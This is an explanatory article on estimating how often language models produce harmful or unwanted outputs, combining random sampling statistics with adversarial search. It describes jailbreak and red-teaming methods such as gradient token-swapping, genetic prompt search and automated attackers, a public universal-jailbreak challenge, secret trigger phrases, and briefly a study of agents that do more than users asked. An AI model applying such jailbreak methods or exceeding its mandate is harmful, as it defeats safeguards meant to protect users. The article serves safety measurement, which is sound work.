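# Combining Monte Carlo sampling with adversarial testing to map the output behaviour of AI models

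## What does it mean to map a model's output behaviour?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every text that might follow it. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, including some that the developer has tried to train away, such as instructions for making a weapon or flattery in place of an honest opinion. Before a release, developers and outside researchers try to find out how often such responses appear. They can use Monte Carlo sampling, which means sending random prompts and counting the bad responses, or adversarial search, which means looking for prompts that produce bad responses. Sampling estimates how often failures occur but seldom finds rare ones, while search can find rare failures but doesn't measure their frequency. Several groups of researchers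 now combine the two methods, hoping to find rare failures and measure how often they occur.

### How a model draws a response

Models work in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A Claude token represents about 3.5 English characters, according to the *Glossary* of Anthropic, Claude's developer. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, compares each pick to the roll of a die (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

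Write x for the prompt, y for the response and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the response's tokens in order. The probability of the whole response is then a product, which Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so under plain sampling every text has some chance of appearing, and what matters is how large that chance is. Some systems do rule out certain texts by discarding the least likely tokens before each pick. Nobody can go through the possible responses one by one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens.

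A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature and then applies the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four possible next words:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
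| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, this removes chance, so the same prompt always gets the same response. In practice, the output of hosted models can still vary, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Willison (2025), quoting work from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to varying server load, which changes how many requests a machine processes together.

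Temperature is part of what a tester measures. A behaviour that never shows up under greedy decoding may show up regularly at temperature 1. Testers can no longer choose the temperature on some recent models. Requests that set it can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This is less of a loss than it sounds, because other users of those models also get the default.

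### Which prompt arrives, and which response follows

Chance affects both the prompt a model receives and the response it gives. The prompt is one of very many that someone might have sent, and the model then samples a response to it. The probabilities of the different prompts make up the prompt distribution, D. Nobody knows D exactly for a model that is not yet in use, so testers substitute conversations from a trial release, a benchmark (a fixed public list of test prompts), or prompts written by another model. For example, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a language model write hundreds of thousands of requests for dangerous information. Any frequency measured this way holds for the substitute prompts, and whether it also holds for real use depends on how similar they are to the prompts people would send.

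A tester can also hold one source of randomness fixed and study the other. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, ran small models at temperature 0, so each prompt had one fixed outcome and only the prompt varied. The researchers estimated the probability that a random prompt would make the model output a given token.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and let the response vary. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, unaltered, from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the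 share of requests that led to a harmful response rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

It would be a mistake to read the 74.0% as a failure rate. A request enters that figure if a single response in 10,000 was harmful, and a user who asks once will nearly always get a refusal from a prompt like that. What the experiment does establish is that one response per prompt says little about what else the model might have answered. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* had made the same complaint in 2024.<br>

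In that paper's experiments, tests that used greedy decoding wrongly passed models as safe and wrongly indicated that "unlearning" (training meant to remove particular knowledge) had worked.

### The quantities on the map

A tester needs a rule for which responses to count. Let h(y) be 1 if the response y shows the target behaviour, meaning the kind of response under test, and 0 if it does not. Angell and colleagues had more than three million responses to classify for each model, too many to read, so they used a judge, which is a classifier and usually another language model. Their judge gave each response a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would have given different results. Most judges also take the prompt as input, but the notation h(y) omits it for brevity. Every probability below is the probability that the judge classifies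 a response as showing the target behaviour, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one response to it shows the target behaviour:

p(x) = Pr[h(y) = 1], with y drawn from the model's responses to x

Jones and colleagues introduced the term for this purpose, and Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query risk. Averaging it over the prompts that arrive gives the overall rate:

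r = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D

The worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability in some set S of prompts:

worst-prompt risk = max p(x), over all x in S

The overall rate and the worst-prompt risk can differ greatly. Suppose users send 1,000 different prompts equally often. On 999 of them the model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, and on the remaining one it misbehaves half the time. The worst-prompt risk is 0.5, while the overall rate is (999 × 0.0001 + 0.5) / 1,000, or about 0.0006, and that one prompt accounts for about five sixths of all the failures. A second model that misbehaves with probability 0.0006 on every prompt has practically the same overall rate, but its worst-prompt risk is some 800 times lower. People who send ordinary prompts fare about equally well with either model. Someone who searches for a prompt that produces the bad response can get it half the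 time from the first model once they find the right prompt, but only about 0.06% of the time from the second, whichever prompt they use.

The worst-prompt risk means little unless the tester also states the set S, because adding prompts to S can raise the maximum but never lower it. Jones and colleagues use n prompts drawn at random from D, so their figure tends to grow with n. Another tester might use prompts produced by an attack. Temperature also affects the risk figures. In ARC's experiments every p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the overall rate is the share of prompts that fail, and a single failing prompt makes the worst-prompt risk 1.

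Here, a map of a model's output behaviour consists of these quantities for a list of target behaviours. For each behaviour, the judge divides all 10⁵⁰⁰ texts into those that show it and those that don't, and the map records the total probability of the texts that show it, for particular prompts and at a particular temperature. The map omits any behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list.

### Counting and searching

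Monte Carlo sampling is the simplest way to build the map. The tester draws n prompts from D and one response to each. If the judge marks k of the responses 1, k/n estimates the overall rate. Drawing n responses to a single prompt x and counting in the same way estimates p(x). The tester doesn't need access to the model's inner workings or a theory of why the model fails. The estimates are right on average, and the tester can calculate confidence bounds for them, a range that probably contains the true value. However, rare behaviours take many draws to observe.

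Rare failures matter because models are used so often. If a model has an overall failure rate of one in a million and is used a million times a day, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. If the uses are independent, the chance of a day with no failure is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, but some days have two or more, which keeps the average at one. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.9%.

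Angell and colleagues give almost the same example but estimate the chance of at least one failure as roughly n × r, which here comes to 1. That product is the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance only when it is well below 1. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk. It approaches 1 as use grows, even though the overall failure rate stays the same. The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, which may not hold for real users. For example, someone who finds a prompt that works and posts it online changes what other people send.

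OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one prompt in a day, a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would happen about a thousand times that day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short account of the work by Jones and colleagues, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with the billions of queries that a model might process daily. A test of a thousand random prompts would have about one chance in a thousand of catching a one-in-a-million failure. How much this should worry a developer depends on the behaviour. A thousand flattering replies among a billion would be a nuisance, but Jones and colleagues have in mind cases where a single failure could be catastrophic.

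Adversarial search is any procedure that looks for prompts with a high p(x), where failures are likely. In the oldest method, usually called red-teaming, human testers write prompts, read the responses and revise. In automated red-teaming, a language model called the attacker writes the prompts, often using the target's earlier responses to improve the next attempt. A tester who has the target model's weights can also use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the prompt would alter the probability of a chosen response. The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, swaps tokens at the end of a prompt to make the target more likely to begin its response agreeably. Beyer and colleagues also describe genetic algorithms, which recombine and mutate promising prompts, and a method that tries thousands of small random variations of one request.

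Researchers usually report the outcome of a search as an attack success rate. They start from a list of goals, say 100 harmful requests, and measure the share for which the attack produces at least one output judged a success within a stated number of attempts. Allowing more attempts can raise the rate but not lower it, so two attack success rates are comparable only if they are based on a similar number of attempts per goal.

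A model can have an attack success rate of 90% and an overall failure rate of one in a million. The attack shows that failing prompts exist and that a determined person with the same tools could find them. How often anyone will send one depends on D, which the search did not take into account. Gradient methods often produce strings of tokens that no ordinary user would type, and such prompts have almost no probability under D. Estimating how often a discovered failure will occur therefore requires accounting for how likely that prompt, and others like it, are under D. One way to do this is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then reweights the results.

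## What can random sampling establish, and with how many samples?

Plain Monte Carlo sampling needs no reweighting, and its error follows from a short calculation. Suppose a tester draws n prompts from D, takes one response to each, and has a judge that makes no mistakes. Each response counts as 1 with probability r, the overall rate, and as 0 otherwise. A single draw of this kind has variance r(1 − r). The average of n independent draws has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

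standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every test score.

For rare failures, the size of the error relative to the rate matters most. An error of 0.001 is small if r is 0.1 and hopeless if r is 0.00001. Dividing the standard error by r gives, for small r,

relative error = √((1 − r) / (nr)) ≈ 1/√(nr)

The product nr is the number of failures the tester can expect to see. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures in the sample. A sample with about 100 failures gives the rate to within about 10%, and one with four failures to within about 50%. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, collecting 100 of them takes 100 million responses.

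### Few failures, or none

Testers often report the estimated failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. This works poorly when the sample contains few failures. If it contains none, the estimated rate and standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by using exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing the observed number or more.

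For ten failures in 10,000 responses, the estimated failure rate is 10⁻³ and the exact interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.84 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues misprint the exponent of the upper end, giving 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the estimate.) For one failure in 10,000, the interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. With no failures, the lower end is zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes when applying the method to language models.

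A clean test still limits how high the rate can be. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent draws show no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the limit:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

r ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n samples would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval splits it between both sides, so its upper end is a little higher, at about 3.7/n.

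The table shows how many independent draws each task takes.

| True rate | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Draws for a relative error of 10% | Chance that 10,000 draws show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 1 million | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 10 million | 90.5% |
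| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 100 million | 99.0% |

Measuring a failure rate to within 10% takes about 33 times as many draws as a tester needs to be likely to see at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt, with p(x) in place of r. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures a prompt's risk by the number of responses a tester must draw to get the first unsafe one. If p(x) is one in a million, the average is a million responses. A tester who draws ten, the paper's example of a reasonable budget, has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing a failure.

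Most public safety benchmarks are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses would complete AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time. Zero failures on AdvBench supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. A developer who reports only that no harmful outputs appeared omits that bound.

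Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. If a tester is trying to tell whether a model's rate is r or r/2, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by ((1 − r)/(1 − r/2))ⁿ. With 520 prompts and r at 1%, the odds fall by a factor of nearly 14, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. With r at 0.1%, they fall by less than a quarter. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a tester could feasibly run, and calculates that when r is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on that many prompts could not halve the odds.

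That ceiling is a judgement about how much sampling is practical, though. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million responses from each of their models, and language models can write hundreds of thousands of prompts. The 1/r growth in the number of draws is harder to avoid. With ten times as many draws, a tester can reach rates only ten times lower, which is one row further in the table.

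### More prompts or more responses

The formulas so far assume a new prompt for every response. Many tests instead draw k responses to each of m prompts. These mk responses are not independent samples of the model's behaviour, because a prompt that produces one failure is likely to produce others.

The variance of the estimated overall rate has two parts. The average of k responses to one prompt x varies around p(x) with variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/k, and p(x) itself varies from prompt to prompt. Adding the two and averaging over m prompts gives

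variance = Var(p(x))/m + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(mk)

Sampling more prompts reduces both terms, while sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second. If the total number of responses is fixed at N = mk, the variance becomes (k × Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))])/N, which is smallest at k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for a different measurement. At k = 1 the numerator equals r(1 − r), so the variance is r(1 − r)/N, the same as for independent draws.

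How much this matters depends on how unevenly the failures are spread. In the earlier example, a model fails half the time on one of 1,000 prompts and once in 10,000 responses on the rest, so r is about 0.0006. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts and one response to each, the estimate has a relative error of about 41%. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, the relative error is about 89%. The second design has a 37% chance of missing the bad prompt entirely, in which case the estimate will probably be far too low. If the elicitation probability were 0.0006 on every prompt, Var(p(x)) would be zero and the two designs would be equally precise.

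Survey statisticians measure the information lost to correlated responses with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent responses. Kaur calculates that with 25 responses per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 responses are as informative as about 290 independent ones. Responses can also be correlated when prompts share a template or questions share a text. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large when it correctly accounted for this grouping.

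A report can also leave out the numbers needed to tell the two levels apart. Kaur found that the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, lists 328 prompts with five responses to each, and four prompts that led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. These counts give an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so the overall rate that users would experience remains unknown.

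Prompts are not always free, however. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is

k = √(c × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / Var(p(x)))

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the ratio under the square root, excluding c, as 0.28 on a set of programming problems. At that ratio, repeated runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The ratio is higher when failures are spread thinly over many prompts, which makes repeated runs more worthwhile. A prompt written by another language model may cost about as much as a response, but one written and checked by a chemist may cost thousands of times more.

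The purpose of the test can also favour more responses per prompt. Someone who cares only about a fixed set of prompts can drop the first term of the variance, because no other prompts could have been in the sample. Comparisons between two models come close to this if both answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such comparisons resampling the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between two and four. Those tests measure the rate of correct answers, which are far more common than the failures in the table above.

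To estimate the elicitation probability of particular prompts, or the highest among them, a tester has to sample each prompt repeatedly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses to the same prompt on 92.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt, which would be enough to classify most prompts by their usual outcome. However, a prompt that produces a harmful response 5% of the time would still almost always count as safe.

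### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues put nearly all their experimental effort into repeating the same requests. Their 313 harmful requests contained no jailbreaks, which are rewordings and tricks used to get around a model's training. The table gives, for each of the five models, the share of requests that led to at least one response judged harmful.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
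|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The lower four models have almost the same scores in the greedy column, and the differences between them rest on very few requests. A score of 1.6% is five requests out of 313, and 0.3% is one. The exact intervals for those two scores overlap (about 0.5% to 3.7% and 0.01% to 1.8%), so nobody could confidently rank the four models from this test. Repeated sampling separates them clearly and can also change the order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few responses, but to more requests after about 1,000 responses each.

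The right-hand column depends on sampling 10,000 responses per request. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in that many responses, so a longer run would find failures on more requests. For each request that produced no failures, the rule of three puts p(x) below about 3 in 10,000. This is much stronger evidence than a single refusal, but a model that receives the request a million times could still fail up to 300 times.

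The three million responses per model are less informative about harmful requests in general. If the 313 requests were a random sample of those that people might send, the term Var(p(x))/313 would remain in the variance however many responses the researchers drew. Their design suits the study of individual requests, for which they later developed an importance-sampling estimator that needs a tenth to a twentieth as many responses.

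### What judge errors do to a low rate

The calculations above assume a perfect judge. A real one makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some failures, and it flags some harmless responses as failures. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, called its sensitivity, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. The rate of flags is then

flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses. Ten million responses would divide as follows.

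| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless responses | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

About 99% of the flags are false, and the flagged rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Drawing more responses only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. A judge with a false-flag rate of f can't measure rates far below f by counting flags alone, however large the sample.

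Measured error rates for safety judges are often much worse than one in 1,000. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, reports a human check of a judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 harmless responses and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones. The responses were deliberately mixed. An ordinary sample from a well-trained model consists mostly of plain refusals, which are easier to classify, so its false-flag rate should be lower. Error rates also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice.

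The best evidence on whether flagged responses are actually harmful comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People read 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT judge, the same one Angell and colleagues used, had flagged as harmful, and rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps this percentage with the share rated harmless.) The responses came from four open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and were produced by several attack methods as well as plain requests. Attacks can produce garbled text that is hard to judge, so the 22% may not hold for the experiment with 313 plain requests.

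Repeated sampling is nevertheless very sensitive to false flags. If a judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, a request that never produces a real failure still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 responses. If false flags were spread evenly over Olmo-3-7B's responses, a rate of about 2 in 100,000 would explain all of the 17.9%, so the judge's true false-flag rate on that model was probably no higher. Explaining the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way would require a rate about seven times as high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with the model, so false flags could account for some of the gap between the two models. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations.

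If a tester knows s and f, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about s and f. Testers estimate s and f from a calibration set of responses that people have labelled and the judge has scored. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a positive verdict on 30% of the responses, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

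For rare failures, the correction requires far more labels. In the example of ten million responses, the flagged rate exceeds f by only about 9 in a million, so a 1% error in f would shift the corrected estimate by about as much as the true rate itself. Estimating f that precisely requires observing about 10,000 false flags. Since f is one in 1,000, people would have to label ten million harmless responses, and a team able to do that would not need the judge.

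Reusing f from an earlier test of another model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that when two models shared one calibration set and the judge was better at assessing one than the other, the corrected comparison could confidently favour the wrong model. The risk was greatest with weak judges, because dividing by a small s − f magnifies any error in the numerator.

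A second judge can help much more than a correction. Suppose it checks only the 10,090 flagged responses, keeps 90% of the real failures and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless responses. About 81 real failures and 100 false flags would remain, so 45% of the remaining flags would be real, compared with under 1% before. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that a second stage helps most when failures are rare, which is also when false flags take up most of the human reviewers' time.

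The gain depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If the second judge repeats the first one's errors, the 10,000 false flags pass through. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second judge from another developer, or a rule-based check on something that can be verified directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges from different sources often agreed unanimously and were wrong, which gives reason to doubt that using another developer is enough. It suggests counting a request as a success for an attack only after several responses to it have been flagged, and multiplying attack success rates by the share of flags that people confirm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate before this adjustment had the lowest after it.

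People can also read the flagged responses themselves. Reading all 10,000 is a large but feasible job, not much bigger than reading the 6,642 in that audit. In the example, this would confirm 90 failures among ten million responses, enough for a relative error of about 11%. Reading a random 1,000 of the flagged responses would find about nine real failures, with a relative error of about a third. Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of AI agents that do more than users asked, traced all three disagreements it re-examined to a person who had misread the definition of the behaviour.

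Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. In the example there are ten of these among almost ten million unflagged responses, and a random check of a few thousand would almost certainly find none. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), reviewers annotated 200 judged responses and found that the judge exaggerated harm but cleared no harmful responses. Even if it had cleared all 200, by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of cleared responses could still be harmful. The share in the example is about one in a million, 15,000 times lower.

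Missed failures also weaken a result with no flags. If a judge catches a fraction s of failures, n responses without a flag put the true failure rate below about 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. The difference is small when the judge catches 90% of failures, but if it catches one in five, 10,000 responses without a flag establish only that the true rate is below about 15 in 10,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares judges with human reviewers on agents that carry out transactions for customers, argues that testers should measure the miss rate and use it to correct the failure rate they report.

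## What do sampling and adversarial search each miss?

Even with a perfect judge, a tester can be misled when a model's failures cluster on a few prompts. Suppose, for example, that users can send any of a million equally likely prompts, which fall into three groups.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of each | Expected failures if users send every prompt once | Share of all failures |
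|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1% |
| 990 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 89% |

The failures add up to about ten per million prompts, so the overall rate is about 1 in 100,000. The worst-prompt risk is 0.9.

A tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random and takes one response to each will see no failure about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, the tester can then put the rate below 3 in 10,000. This bound is correct, but it is thirty times the true rate. Most samples of this size contain none of the ten bad prompts. They contain about ten of the 990 prompts in the middle group, but a single response to each will almost certainly be harmless.

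When the tester does see a failure, the estimate is too high. One failure in 10,000 draws gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate. With this sample size, the estimate can only be zero or at least ten times the true rate. The failure is still a useful lead, because there is an 89% chance that it came from one of the ten bad prompts, and the tester can check by sending the same prompt again.

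Now suppose that someone searches for failures, finds one of the ten prompts, and sends it repeatedly. The model fails 90% of the time. A model with only one such prompt could give the same result, though its overall failure rate would be about 2 in a million. So could a model with 100,000 of them, which would fail 9% of the time in ordinary use. The 90% is the failure rate for one prompt, and it doesn't indicate how many others like it exist.

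If the tester also knows how often users send that prompt, the result sets a lower limit on the overall rate. Here the prompt makes up a millionth of use, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.000001, or 9 in 10 million. Together with a random test that found no failures, this places the overall rate between 9 in 10 million and 3 in 10,000, so the upper limit is more than 300 times the lower. For a real model, nobody knows the probability of one exact text, and a search can yield a rate only if the tester can reweight its results.

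Attack success rates have the same limitation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each rate as an estimate of a particular probability. That probability depends on the mix of goals, the standard for success, the attacker's assumed resources and how the tester combines repeated attempts, none of which describes what ordinary users send. Changing any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same.

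### What a found failure or a failed search proves

Finding a failure proves that the model can fail in that way, provided the judge was right. A person can easily check a single response and resend the prompt to see whether the failure was a fluke. According to Kaur, if a test procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by up to 100. A random sample with no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable of it.

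How a failure should change a tester's estimate of the overall failure rate depends on how the tester found it. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, sends 520 random prompts and sees one failure. At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five. By Kaur's formula, seeing only one lowers the odds of the higher rate almost sevenfold. The tester can't reason this way about a failure found by adversarial search, because the searcher chose prompts that seemed likely to cause failures.

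A failed adversarial search shows only that the method used did not succeed within its budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two large searches of this kind. Anthropic had built a system of filters around its model Claude and invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found none. Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight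 forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The public test does not show that the prototype also had a universal jailbreak, because the two systems and their lists of questions were different. The prototype also refused many more harmless requests, which may have made it harder to break. The timing within the public test is better evidence, because if Anthropic had closed the test after five days, the result would have been zero successes against a system that did have a universal jailbreak.

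A search that finds no failures can still be strong evidence of safety if the tester knows how often it would have found one that existed. Compare the model with ten bad prompts to a model in which those ten are as safe as the 999,000. Suppose a search finds at least one of the ten 90% of the time when they exist. If it finds none, the odds that they exist fall tenfold. If it would have found one only 5% of the time, the odds fall by 5%. Drawing 10,000 random samples without a failure lowers the same odds by about 9%. An empty result from a good search can therefore be much more reassuring than a clean random sample, while one from a poor search is less reassuring.

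A laboratory can measure how often a search succeeds by running it against a reference model known to have the failure. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. To interpret a search's result, they would also need to know how often it succeeds against acceptably safe models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, so a failed search lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third.

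The number of prompts in a search is also a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Treating the hundred prompts as independent draws and applying the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3%, but this would not be a limit on any rate that users experience.

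### Failures too rare to occur, and failures that a search misses

Jones and colleagues, who forecast failures from random prompts, argue that optimising for failures produces both false positives and false negatives. They call a failure a false positive if it is real but too rare to come up in practice. Suppose a gradient search finds a meaningless string of tokens that makes the model fail 90% of the time, and each prompt from an ordinary user has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being that string. At a billion prompts a day, someone would send it about once in 2,700 years. Delaying a release to fix it would do very little for ordinary users.

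The urgency of a rare failure found by search depends on the volume of use. In the million-prompt example, a service that handles a million prompts a day would have about nine failures a day from the ten bad prompts. A small firm that sends 1,000 prompts a year would have a failure of any kind about once a century, so the same search result could be irrelevant to it.

Adversarial search can miss failures in two ways. It may cover the wrong kind of prompt, for example by trying different endings for one English request when the failures occur in another language or late in a long conversation, and more searching of the same kind would not help. It may also stall before it reaches the prompts on which the model fails most.

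A search is especially likely to stall when it relies on observed failures. Suppose an automated attacker samples ten responses to each prompt and keeps whichever prompt fails more often. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will show no failure 99% of the time, so the attacker can hardly ever distinguish it from one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Yet the first prompt is 10,000 times more likely to produce a failure, and may be closer to one that fails regularly. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can detect such differences directly. Even then, a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a prompt that no single change improves.

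*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the paper behind ARC's temperature-0 experiments, describes an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly work back from. A search for a prompt that produces one chosen code would fail, but the share of prompts that produce it is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. In an ordinary language model, a failure that depends on a secret trigger phrase could be similarly hard to find.

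### When a rare prompt becomes common

The objection about false positives holds only while people keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more likely later, especially when an adversary chooses them. For example, the meaningless string's probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ was based on how people wrote prompts before anyone knew about it, but an attacker who has read about it can easily paste it in.

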